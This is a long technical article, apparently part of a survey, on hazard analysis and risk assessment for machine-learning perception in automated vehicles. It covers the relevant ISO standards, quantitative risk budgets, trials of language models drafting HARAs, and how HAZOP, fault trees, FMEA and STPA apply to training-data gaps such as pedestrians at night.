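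Salay and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 acknowledges that its definition of a hazard is restricted. A note to the definition gives a more general one, "potential source of harm", and limits the narrower wording to the standard's scope. ISO 26262 does require manufacturers to address reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could include a driver who stops watching an automated steering function. Salay and colleagues consider it too simple to treat such cases as misuse, because a driver whose skills have faded through reliance on the car is not misusing it.

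ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers both problems and mentions machine learning as a case where they are particularly relevant. Its analysis follows a chain of causes. A functional insufficiency, such as a camera-based detector's weakness against glare, has no effect until a triggering condition, such as low sun, activates it. The detector may then miss a pedestrian, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. This may be harmless if a radar detects the same person, but if the radar also fails, the car does not brake. This hazardous behaviour leads to harm only if someone is on the crossing and nobody prevents the collision. Engineers can break the chain at any link, for instance by adding a sensor or by restricting where and when the function operates.

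Overreliance fits into the same chain. ISO's example is a Level 2 motorway assistant, which steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises, with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm requires three things to coincide:

- one triggering condition makes the assistant steer along a wrong path
- the driver is not paying attention and does not correct it
- another triggering condition makes the camera fail to notice the inattentive driver

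ISO treats the camera's failure as a functional insufficiency in its own right. The manufacturer therefore has to consider how well the car detects an inattentive driver, rather than simply blame the driver for the crash.

ISO 21448 also requires an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk may remain. It can be a number derived from traffic statistics, such as one accident per X kilometres, where the standard leaves X open. It can also be a comparison with something drivers already handle. For instance, engineers might limit the steering force of a lane-keeping assistant so that a mistaken intervention moves the car no more than a gust of side wind would.

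### Components rated QM

A hazard can also drop out of the HARA because it is rated QM (quality management), a level at which ISO 26262 requires no safety measures. Developers often conclude that the components behind such a hazard need no further safety analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (February 2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, disputes this conclusion.

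The example is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. Perception software determines whether the car is on a motorway. If the car is on a similar road close to a motorway, the software may misclassify that road as the motorway and offer hands-off driving there. The driver accepts, the system computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

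In the HARA, Abbaspour and colleagues rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6 and give QM. In the safety goal entry, they add that the hazard is not safety relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the function only inside its ODD. In their ISO 21448 analysis, they give the same severity and controllability ratings but reach the opposite conclusion, because a hazard with both ratings above zero requires an assessment of the remaining risk even when exposure is low.

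For the example, they assume that the risk is too high. They then require the system to confirm its location with several kinds of sensor, and derive nine requirements for the perception software. For instance, if its confidence that the car is inside the ODD falls below 0.80, the system must begin alerting the driver and slowing the car within 100 milliseconds.

The example shows how a hazard with severe consequences can be ignored under ISO 26262 because the situation is rare. ISO 21448 already covers it, so the fault lies with companies that stop at the HARA. The numbers are less convincing. One requirement permits one false classification in ten hours of operation, or one per 1,000 km at 100 km/h. The illustrative risk target is at most one undesired event per million kilometres, so no more than one in 1,000 false classifications may lead to such an event. Abbaspour and colleagues give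 no evidence for a ratio that low.

One proposal would have developers carry out a full ISO 21448 analysis of every AI perception component, whatever its rating, and apply ISO/PAS 8800 where that analysis finds a hazard. This would add considerable work to driver assistance projects, where many ratings have so far been low because a driver supervises the system.

### How a car's decisions change its exposure

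An analyst can rate only the situations on the list. Becker and colleagues could cover a brake system with 201 situations because a driver expects only a few things from brakes. Warg and colleagues argue that such a list cannot work for a car that drives itself, because the number of relevant situations is virtually infinite unless the ODD is very limited. ISO 26262 nevertheless requires an argument that the safety goals are complete, and a review of that argument with the standard's highest degree of independence.

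They also object to treating exposure as a fact about traffic that analysts can look up. Suppose a fault limits the brakes to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is dangerous if a human driver approaches a pedestrian at speed and expects full braking. An automated car that detects the fault can slow down in advance. From 50 km/h, a car stops in about 12 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s² and about 24 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². From 35 km/h, the car with the fault also stops in about 12 metres.

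Even a comfort setting can change the exposure. If developers program the car to plan its driving so that it rarely brakes harder than 3 m/s², it will seldom need more than 4 m/s². Analysts therefore cannot say how often weak brakes would matter until they know how the car drives. But the HARA is supposed to come first and provide the requirements for the driving software, so the reasoning risks becoming circular.

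Finally, a fixed exposure class doesn't account for differences between times and places. Snow depends on the season, and pedestrians run across some streets far more often than others. Warg and colleagues would prefer the car to use current local information instead of one average that engineers chose years earlier.

The conventional method can still work for a simple vehicle. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies it to a driverless vehicle in a depot. The researchers examined each function with four guide words (loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent) and found eight hazards. They rated these for two speed ranges, below 10 mph (16 km/h) and 10 to 25 mph (16 to 40 km/h), and for areas with and without pedestrian restrictions, which gives at most 32 combinations. Their procedure came from other researchers'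 work on an unmanned road maintenance vehicle. Warg and colleagues accept that such a procedure may be feasible for simple vehicles but do not expect it to scale.

Lurie and Miller (2018), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment beyond ISO 26262*, were more optimistic. They divided the task into parts, grouped situations that should have the same effect into equivalence classes, and described conditions by parameters with safe limits. They report that this made the HARA of an automated vehicle manageable. However, a manageable list can still be incomplete. An engineer may put two crossings in the same class even though a trained detector works at one and fails at the other, for example because of an unusual background.

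### A frequency budget for each kind of injury

Warg and colleagues propose a quantitative risk norm that does not require a list of situations. Developers first define classes of consequence, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and set a maximum frequency for each. They can also add classes for events that injure nobody. For example, a car that passes within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h frightens the pedestrian, and a manufacturer would want to limit how often this happens.

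Next, the developers sort all possible incidents into types, each with its own frequency limit. Write *f*ₖ for the limit on incident type *k*, *p*ₖⱼ for the share of those incidents that lead to consequence *j*, and *B*ⱼ for the budget for that consequence. For every *j*, the limits must satisfy

Σₖ *p*ₖⱼ · *f*ₖ < *B*ⱼ

The table below gives an example with three incident types and invented figures per billion hours of driving. The 70/30 split in the first row comes from Warg and colleagues, who also invented it as an illustration.

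| Incident type | Limit | Light injury | Moderate or severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 200 | 140 | 60 | 0 |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 to 70 km/h | 40 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 100 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | | 232 | 96 | 12 |
| Budget | | 300 | 100 | 10 |

The deaths exceed their budget by 2. If the developers lower the second limit from 40 to 25, that row contributes 5 deaths instead of 8, and the total falls to 9. They could also tighten the limit on collisions between vehicles. The norm leaves the choice to them, and the easier option depends on the design.

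Each limit becomes a safety goal. The first limits the car to fewer than 200 collisions per billion hours with pedestrians and cyclists at speeds below 10 km/h. It includes nothing about crossings, weather or brakes. If every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one type, the set of safety goals is complete by definition. A real classification would therefore need many more rows, including rows for accidents that the car causes between other road users without being hit itself.

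A single numerical limit would cover all causes, whether a chip breaks, a programmer makes a mistake or a trained model fails to detect a person. This would combine the separate analyses under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It would also address a weakness in how requirements inherit an ASIL. A safety goal rated ASIL A can lead to requirements for thousands of software elements, each also rated A. If 1,000 elements could each violate the goal once in a billion hours, the car could violate it 1,000 times in that period. The ASIL rules do not require developers to add up these rates, but a numerical limit would.

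### Setting and verifying the budgets

Warg and colleagues do not say how many deaths are acceptable. They expect society and customers to impose an upper limit, which they call political, and want the norm to be consistent with what the industry and researchers regard as the state of the art. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that companies use for acceptance criteria under ISO 21448:

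- the new system must be at least as good overall as what it replaces
- its benefits to safety must outweigh any new risks
- the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable
- the technology may add only a little to people's existing risk of death

These principles can lead to quite different budgets. For example, a car slightly safer than an average driver satisfies the first principle but may fail the third if a better sensor is affordable. A manufacturer that chooses both the principle and the budget sets its own standard, so a regulator would probably have to be involved.

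Warg and colleagues expect some people to object to any document that permits a certain number of deaths, and reply that the ASILs already involve such a tolerance, only less visibly. A harder problem is how the harm is distributed. Because children are harder to detect, all the victims could be children even if the car stayed within its total limit on deaths. Warg and colleagues consider this hardly acceptable. Developers would need separate limits for such groups, and somebody would have to decide which groups get one.

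Verification becomes harder as the consequences become more serious. In the example, the budget is 10 deaths per billion hours, or one per 100 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a car meets it, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours of representative driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate those hours, and a major software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant. To verify the budget for slow collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the same fleet would need less than two years.

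The manufacturer could use the shares in the table to estimate the number of deaths based on the number of minor incidents, which are more frequent. Warg and colleagues think research and national accident statistics provide much of the data for these shares. But those statistics describe accidents with human drivers, who usually brake before they hit someone. A car that has not detected a pedestrian does not brake, so its collisions may be more severe.

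Another way is to calculate the frequency from the reliability of the parts. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss the same one once in a million if their errors were independent. If both were trained on the same images, the rate at which both miss the same pedestrian could be close to one in 1,000.

Warg and colleagues accept that developers will still have to analyse situations when they design and test the car. Their method makes the list of safety goals complete, which a conventional HARA cannot guarantee, but developers must still do most of the work of showing that the car meets those goals.

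### Drafting a HARA with language models

Every new function, and often every extension of the ODD, requires analysts to revisit the HARA. Several groups have therefore tried to draft it with large language models. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, a team from Volvo Cars, Zenseact and two universities in Gothenburg, built a chain of six prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4. The only input is a description of the function. A script then passes the results from one prompt to the next without human help:

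1. List the malfunctions of the function.
2. Create 20 different road layouts, with features such as slopes, curves and bridges.
3. Expand each combination of malfunction and road layout into detailed scenarios that could cause harm.
4. Rate the severity and give a reason.
5. Write safety goals for every event rated above S0.
6. Divide the events into four groups by type of malfunction and severity, and select the five most representative from each.

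The process takes less than a day. It does not rate exposure or controllability, so it does not produce ASILs. Nouri and colleagues call the result a "version zero" that engineers can correct and extend.

They tested the chain on a function that swerves to avoid a collision, because little had been published about it. In a preliminary experiment, they asked GPT-4 for a HARA without describing the function. It gave sensible hazards for automatic emergency braking, which is well documented, but incorrect results for the swerving function. A test on a familiar function may therefore measure the model's recall of its training data.

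In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) then gave the 20 selected events to nine safety experts from three companies, without telling them whether a person or a machine had done the analysis. The experts returned 71 comments. Some comments concerned several events and others were outside the scope of the study, so the total does not give an error rate, but many of the errors would have affected the safety requirements. One event was rated S2 for severity although the car might have been travelling at 130 km/h. In another, the scenario had a truck approaching from the left, but the explanation of the severity described it as a large stationary object. One reviewer warned that the scenarios were so detailed that they could artificially lower the exposure rating, as with the pedestrian in the dark coat.

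The experts disagreed about whether the draft covered the relevant hazardous events, and two of the nine judged that it did not. One of them saw no systematic approach behind the scenarios but, after learning about the language model, conceded that people have no systematic method either. Many safety goals also overlapped because the model had written each in a separate conversation.

For a second trial, Nouri and colleagues added a step that searches for existing safety goals, and gave an in-house GPT-4 the participating company's detailed HARA procedure. Four engineers tried the system on a new function of their own. They found the safety goals generally well structured, but some were irrelevant and others did not fully cover the hazard. The researchers decided against letting the model filter out irrelevant goals because it might also remove important ones.

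Other researchers keep an engineer involved at every step. LASAR, a tool that Hillen and colleagues presented in *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2024), suggests ratings with arguments and examples, and the engineer decides. Hillen and colleagues considered the output of language models too unreliable for safety documents without human review and approval. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a paper on another hazard analysis method, questions whether language models can reason about severity or controllability in the way LASAR requires. If they cannot, a well-written justification may make a wrong rating harder for the engineer to notice.

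Wu and colleagues quantified these doubts in September 2026. Their benchmark, SAFARI, contains 3,000 cases of unwanted drive force from industrial projects, rated by certified safety engineers. Two reviewers checked each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases, giving them three solved examples each time.

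The models almost always identified who was at risk. They did much worse at describing how the malfunction leads to an accident in the given situation, where the best score was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. They often left out details such as a slope or the distance to the next car. Given these results, Wu and colleagues are rather generous in calling the hazard texts "plausible".

The risk ratings were also poor. Wu and colleagues measured them by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false assignments and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 for the ASIL and assigned the correct one in 41.5% of cases. A program with a few fixed rules, such as S3 for any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, scored 0.171. The program beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on the ASIL and 13 on controllability.

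Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them more likely to rate a hazard as QM when its true rating was ASIL A, B or C, which is the most dangerous error. Across all nine models, the share of such hazards rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Overall accuracy can hide this increase because QM is common in the data. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated more cases correctly with written reasoning (44.6% instead of 38.7%), but its macro-F1 fell from 0.259 to 0.202.

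For the person crossing 33 metres ahead, a model made the opposite error and rated controllability C3 instead of C1, which raised the rating from B to D. Such an error creates unnecessary work, and a reviewer is likely to question it. A hazard that the model wrongly rates QM may receive no further analysis under ISO 26262, so reviewers have to check the events rated QM as carefully as the others. Wu and colleagues recommend using the models to explore hazards and help with documentation, with expert review focused on missing context and controllability. Their results cover a single malfunction, and stronger models have appeared since the tests.

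## Tracing hazards to the model and its training data

The HARA produces a list of rated hazards, and engineers then have to find out what could cause each one. In a conventional brake system, they look for short circuits, corrupted firmware and faulty logic. If the system includes a trained detector, they also have to examine how the developers collected the data and trained the model.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety analysis of the dataset in clause 11 and that of the AI system in clause 13, according to the table of contents published by DIN. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, lists a safety analysis among the requirements for the design phase. Developers must analyse the outputs of the AI system and, where reasonably practicable, its architectural elements, to determine whether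 it can meet its safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues list six suitable methods: event trees, Bayesian networks, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), fault tree analysis, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

### A shortage of pedestrians at night

The following example uses invented figures to compare these four methods. A driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian on a crossing, a hazard that can be rated ASIL D. Its camera-based detector learned from 200,000 labelled pedestrians, but only 2,000 of them (1%) were recorded at night. On the road, the car encounters 25% of pedestrians at night. The detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night.

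If the test set has the same small share of night images, the developers measure a miss rate of

0.99 · 1% + 0.01 · 20% ≈ 1.2%

On the road, the miss rate is

0.75 · 1% + 0.25 · 20% = 5.75%

This is almost five times the measured value, although the developers made no mistake in the test itself.

### Faults peculiar to learned components

Salay and colleagues identify several types of fault that programmed software does not have, including a shortage of data and faults in the structure of the network. They exclude faults that only look specific to machine learning. For example, if a neuron randomly changes its connections while the car is driving, the cause is an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network.

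*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers et al., 2020) describes nine concerns, which Radlak and colleagues summarise. Four are about how a trained network behaves, for example that its confidence values are unreliable. The other five roughly match the faults in this table, which applies them to the night example.

| Fault | Example | Why a test may not reveal it |
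|---|---|---|
| Gap in the data | Few pedestrians at night | The test set has the same gap |
| Wrong labels | Annotators overlook people in dark clothing | They overlook them in the test images too, so a miss counts as correct |
| Errors shared between sets | Training and test images come from the same night drive | The detector has already seen nearly identical images |
| A loss that ignores risk | A missed pedestrian on the pavement counts as much as one in front of the car | The average improves even if the dangerous misses do not |
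| Drift | A city replaces its street lamps after the car's release | The test took place earlier |

These faults can reinforce each other. Training minimises average error, and only 1% of the pedestrians in the data appear at night. If the developers halve the misses at night, from 20% to 10%, the average miss rate falls by 0.1 percentage points. Lowering the daytime rate from 1% to 0.9% would have about the same effect, so training does little to favour the safer improvement. Counting each night pedestrian 33 times would restore their correct share of a quarter. But the detector would still be trained on the same 2,000 people at night, and might overfit to them.

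### Whether every failure is just a wrong output

Salay and colleagues saw no need for a new kind of failure analysis, because even these new faults lead only to incorrect outputs.

This is true of a single image, but a car driving past a stop sign usually captures many images of it. In Hawkins's example, a detector must recognise a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds. At ten frames per second, the detector could miss the sign in about three of 58 frames, and the software that decides when to brake would still have plenty of evidence.

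*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its definition of a failure from a software engineering standard, which includes a system's inability to perform a function within specified limits. By this definition, three missed frames are not a failure of the stop sign detector. However, a detector that misses one sign in twenty completely and recognises the others in every frame also reaches 95% on average, and the car drives past the sign it missed. The shortage of night data causes complete misses like this, because it stays dark during the whole approach. Every car with the same model has the same weakness, whereas a broken chip affects only one car.

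"Incorrect output" is also too broad a category for analysing consequences. Hawkins distinguishes between objects that the detector misses, adds or misplaces. Missing a pedestrian can lead to a collision with that person, while detecting one who isn't there can lead to a collision with the car behind. Salay and colleagues are right that a conventional failure analysis can cover both errors. But analysts need to record what kind of error occurs, under which conditions and for how long, because an overall error rate would not show these differences.

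### Guide words (HAZOP)

Engineers developed HAZOP for chemical plants in the early 1970s. The method assumes that hazards arise when a system deviates from what its designers intended. A team of experts divides the system into parts, called nodes, and lists the attributes of each. The team combines every attribute with guide words such as "no", "more" or "less", and discusses what each combination could mean and what harm it could do. For a valve, "more flow" is one such deviation.

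In the night example, the node is the training set, and one attribute is the pedestrians recorded at night. A team might produce entries like these:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less | The set contains fewer pedestrians at night than the ODD requires | The detector misses people in the dark |
| Part of | All of them are standing under street lamps | It misses people on unlit roads |
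| As well as | Annotators have also labelled reflections on wet roads as people | The car brakes for no reason |
| Other than | The night images are artificially darkened daytime images | The detector fails in the glare of real headlights |

The first entry identifies the shortage before anyone has recorded an image. In the last entry, Willers and colleagues also caution against using synthetic images as a remedy, because these can look realistic to people and still differ so much from real images that test results on them mean little.

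The team will find the shortage only if it thinks of lighting as an attribute. If the developers never intended the data to include night driving, its absence is not a deviation from their intent, so the team has to start from the ODD and not from the data plan. The guide words may also need changing. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes that the standard has none for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. Adding more takes time because the number of combinations grows quickly. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes this growth as a weakness of HAZOP and adds that success depends greatly on the analysts. A HAZOP also does not determine how many examples of pedestrians at night would be enough.

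### Fault trees

A fault tree analysis works backwards from one unwanted event. Analysts write the event at the top and its immediate causes below it, joined by an AND gate if all of them must occur together or an OR gate if one is enough. They repeat this for each cause until they reach causes they do not want to divide further.

The top event is that the car does not detect a pedestrian on the crossing at night. If the car has a radar as well as a camera, both must miss the person for this to happen (an AND gate). The camera channel can fail because of a hardware fault, a programming error or a miss by the trained detector (an OR gate). The analysts add the shortage of training data below the detector's miss, as a cause.

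They can then calculate a probability. If the detector misses 20% of pedestrians at night, the radar misses 10%, and the errors are independent, both miss the same person in

0.20 · 0.10 = 0.02

or 2% of encounters, leaving aside the small contribution of hardware and programming faults. An analyst who uses the detector's average miss rate of 1.2% from the test gets 0.12%, which is about 17 times too low. The tree does not reveal this mistake.

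The independence assumption can also be wrong. Suppose the radar has its own trained detector, and annotators labelled the radar data by looking at the camera images. People who were invisible in the dark images then have no labels in either set. The same cause appears under both branches of the tree, so the analysts should not multiply the two rates. In the worst case, the camera misses everyone the radar misses, and the probability rises from 2% to 10%.

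A fault tree shows how a known defect in the data leads to an accident, but it is less useful for discovering defects. If the analysts stop at "detector misses pedestrian", the training data never appear in the tree. Each hazard also needs its own tree, so a tree for missed pedestrians would not include the reflections that make the car brake unnecessarily.

### Failure modes and effects (FMEA)

FMEA works in the opposite direction. Analysts list the parts of a system or the steps of a process, ask how each could fail, and follow the effects upwards. For training data, they can apply the process version to collection, labelling and testing. Traditionally, they rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. The ratings below are invented.

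| Step | Failure | Existing check | Severity · occurrence · detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Drivers skip some of the planned night drives | The team counts only the total number of images | 10 · 5 · 8 = 400 |
| Labelling | Annotators overlook people in dark clothing | A second annotator repeats 10% of the images | 10 · 6 · 5 = 300 |
| Splitting | Images from one night drive end up in both the training and test sets | None | 10 · 3 · 9 = 270 |

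This is the most practical of the four results because each row lists a step and a check that the team can improve. For example, counting day and night images separately would make the skipped drives much easier to notice. FMEA also works well for wrong labels, which appear in a fault tree only if an analyst already suspects them.

However, the first row counts as a failure only because the plan included night drives. If the plan had left them out, the drivers would have followed it correctly and the recording step would not have failed. To find that omission, the analysts would have to examine the planning step as well. FMEA also treats failures one at a time, but the failures in the first and third rows are worse together than either is alone, because the skipped drives weaken the detector and the shared images hide that weakness in the test.

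### Control and feedback (STPA)

STPA, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as a problem of control and does not require any part to have failed. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram that shows who or what controls what, and which feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

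- the controller does not take the action when it is needed
- the controller takes it when it causes a hazard
- the action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the action ends too soon or lasts too long

Finally, they work out scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action.

The car's planning software controls the brakes. It acts unsafely if it does not brake while a pedestrian is on the crossing, for example because the detector has reported a clear road. So far, the result resembles the fault tree.

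But a control structure can also include the people who develop the car. A manager who approves new versions of the detector is a controller, and the test results are the manager's feedback. The unsafe action is to approve night driving with a detector that misses one in five pedestrians at night. The manager can make this mistake by seeing only the average miss rate of 1.2%. The analysts would therefore require a separate miss rate for pedestrians at night before any approval. They might also notice that cars on the road report few missed pedestrians, because a car cannot report a pedestrian it has not detected.

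STPA leads analysts to this missing feedback more directly than the other three methods do, but it gives no probability and tends to produce many scenarios. Analysts who draw only the control structure inside the car may never reach the training data.

### Use of the methods and evidence for them

Researchers have applied these methods to a range of learning systems. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses HAZOP to identify hazards and fault trees to analyse how component failures lead to system failures. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the guide word method. Recent applications outside the car industry include *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026). The mammography project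 uses SHARD, a relative of HAZOP that follows data from one function to the next. It extends the category of wrong values from data to physical outputs, so the category covers excessive force by the robot as well as misinterpreted sensor readings.

In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) compare all four methods for driving data and give missing pedestrians at night as an example of what HAZOP can find. They recommend HAZOP and STPA for a dataset's requirements and design, and fault trees and FMEA for its design and implementation. The night example is consistent with this, since HAZOP and STPA could reveal a gap in the plan for the dataset.

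The paper compares the methods by listing their strengths and limitations, but it does not count the defects that each method finds. It says its case study applies the methods to derive dataset requirements, but the case study checks whether a dataset meets existing requirements, such as containing at least 10,000 fully annotated images. The case study uses equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing. Its only hazard, that the model mistakes shadows for obstacles, comes from error guessing. A fairer comparison would plant known defects in a dataset, such as missing night images and shifted labels, and give the same dataset to separate teams that each use a different method.

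### CV-HAZOP, a list of visual hazards

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the guide word method more concretely, to a general model of how a computer vision system obtains information. In this model, light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches the camera, and an algorithm then processes the camera's data. They divided the model into seven locations, including one for interactions between objects and two for the camera's optics and electronics.

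They described the locations by 52 parameters. They added ten guide words for space and time, such as "in front of/behind" and "faster/slower", to the seven standard ones, which gave 52 · 17 = 884 combinations. For example, "less" applied to the camera's exposure means that the sensor captures less light than expected and loses detail. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts worked on the analysis for a year. Several of them examined each location separately and then compared their results. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the final list contained 947 entries.

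Radlak and colleagues cite a figure of 1,470 hazards. Zendel (2023), *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, confirms that this is the size of the full online list. The figure in the original paper is 947. The entries describe conditions that reduce image quality, such as glare or motion blur, rather than hazards in the ISO 26262 sense. Zendel relates them to the safety of the intended functionality. Many would be triggering conditions in the terms of ISO 21448.

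Zendel and colleagues checked the list against public test data for stereo vision, which calculates distances from two cameras' images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task and looked for at least one example of each. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained examples of 76 (26%). Two versions of Middlebury, a set of indoor scenes, contained examples of 57 (20%) and 34 (12%).

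They also tested whether the hazards made the task harder. In the areas the experts had marked, the error rates of six stereo algorithms were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for the whole images. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rates as the whole images, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. The results for KITTI are less reliable because only 37% of the pixels in the marked areas had a reference measurement. Reflections and very dark surfaces disturb both the cameras and the laser scanner that provides the reference.

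The original list was so general that analysts could interpret the same entry quite differently. In a follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) rewrote it as 117 specific entries for stereo vision and checked five families of datasets against them. No family covered more than 16 entries, and together they covered 48. Another 50 were missing from all of them, including a cracked lens, dried mud on one camera and a cloud of pollen or leaves. The analysts had set aside some other entries, for example because they disagreed about them or the images lacked reference measurements.

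One suitable image was enough for an entry to count as covered. A dataset with a single image of a dark street would therefore pass the check for darkness, so the method can reveal a missing condition but not a shortage like the one in the night example. It also does not cover wrong labels or shared images, because none of the seven locations is the training set.

In 2018, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues used the list to build WildDash, a test set for driving. They grouped the relevant hazards into ten clusters, such as underexposure and dirt or reflections on the windscreen, and selected images from dashcam videos recorded around the world. The first version had 70 public test images and 156 hidden ones. Fifteen of the hidden images, including one of an aquarium, were outside the task, and a good system should mark its output for them as invalid.

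The task was to assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The score measures how much the predicted and labelled areas overlap, from 0 to 100. A model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German city streets, scored 63.8 on the Cityscapes validation images and 15.4 on the hidden WildDash images. Part of this drop is due to unfamiliar countries and cameras, not just the visual hazards. Still, it shows that a good score on images from the same source as the training data does not guarantee a good score on other images.

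A second model, trained on a larger and more varied dataset, scored 29.8 on the hidden images overall, with 31.3 for city scenes and 19.6 for tunnels. Zendel and colleagues attribute the poor tunnel score to low light, uniform surfaces and the small number of tunnels in the training data, but the experiment cannot separate these causes. To find out how much of the problem comes from a shortage of data, developers would have to add tunnel images, retrain the model and test it again. They would have to run the same test with added images of pedestrians at night to find out how much a shortage of data contributes to that problem.

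## Deriving dataset requirements from safety requirements

A dataset requirement is a checkable statement of what the training, validation or test data must contain and how annotators must label them. For example, requiring enough night images before the first test drive is cheaper than discovering a shortage after training and recording more. A dataset requirement should follow from a safety requirement so that an assessor can trace it back to a hazard, but ISO 26262 contains no method for deriving one from the other.

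The dataset specification fits in an existing ISO 26262 work product, the software safety requirements specification in Part 6. Radlak and colleagues put it there, together with the labelling policy and the split between training, validation and test data. They expect this work product to be one of the hardest to write. Salay and Czarnecki also put the dataset specification there. Under their amended requirement 6.4.1ML, a team writes a specification of the data and the strongest partial specification it can.

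### How a partial specification shapes the data

These two parts are connected, because a constraint on a detector's behaviour also says something about the images and labels it should learn from. Besides preconditions, postconditions and invariants, a partial specification can contain equivariants, in which a change *g* in the input must cause a matching change *g*′ in the output:

*F*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*F*(*x*))

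If an image shifts 20 pixels to the right, for example, the box a detector draws around a pedestrian should also shift 20 pixels to the right.

| Constraint | Example for pedestrian detection | Use for the data |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The image comes from a camera at windscreen height | Leave out aerial views |
| Postcondition, as a sufficient condition | A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian | Generate such figures and label them as pedestrians |
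| Postcondition, as a necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 2.4 m tall | Generate taller objects and label them as something else |
| Invariant | Snow does not change whether a pedestrian is present | Add snow to a labelled image and keep the label |
| Equivariant | A shift of the image shifts the box | Shift the image and the box together |
| Probabilistic constraint | Pedestrians' heights follow a known distribution | Compare the heights in the dataset with it |

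The probabilistic constraint cannot show that any single label is wrong, but it can reveal that a dataset contains too few children.

A constraint that has exceptions can put wrong labels into the data. Britain has crossings for horse riders, and a mounted rider can be taller than 2.4 m. A program that ruled out pedestrians above that height would mislabel the rider, and the detector would learn to ignore a person for whom the car should stop. Invariants also have limits, since enough snow hides a pedestrian completely. Mirroring images, a common way to double a dataset, makes British traffic appear to drive on the right.

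Nobody can fully specify concepts such as "leg" in pixels, and this grounding problem also affects the dataset requirements. A requirement for enough children or partly hidden people can be checked only if annotators agree on who is a child and how much of a person is hidden. A wire-frame model of the body could help measure hidden limbs, but it would not determine who counts as a child.

Salay and Czarnecki specify the dataset using a method from software testing. They divide each characteristic of the input, such as lighting or distance, into classes and select samples from different combinations of these classes. They also want riskier inputs to be better represented, so that the detector makes fewer errors where errors do the most harm.

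Generated images help only with cases that resemble known ones closely enough for a program to derive the label. For other cases, Salay and Czarnecki mention running two autopilots in the same vehicle and collecting the situations in which the two disagree.

### From a pedestrian crossing to 14 data requirements

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through the whole derivation for one scenario, in which a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing in a British town in daylight and in varying weather. To keep the example simple, people cross the road only at the crossing. The vehicle "shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing", a requirement that would apply equally to a car without machine learning. The paper leaves out the opposite requirement, that the car should not stop unnecessarily.

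From this they derived requirements for the object detector, which receives 30 images per second from a stereo camera:

- At 50 metres from the crossing, it must identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or within a metre of it.
- It must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame in five.
- It must locate each pedestrian to within 50 cm.
- It must perform as required throughout the ODD.
- It must also do so despite defined component failures, such as a scratched lens.

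The safety requirements allow some missed frames because the car's computing power is limited and the software that receives the detections ignores changes in a single frame. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 2.8 metres in five frames.

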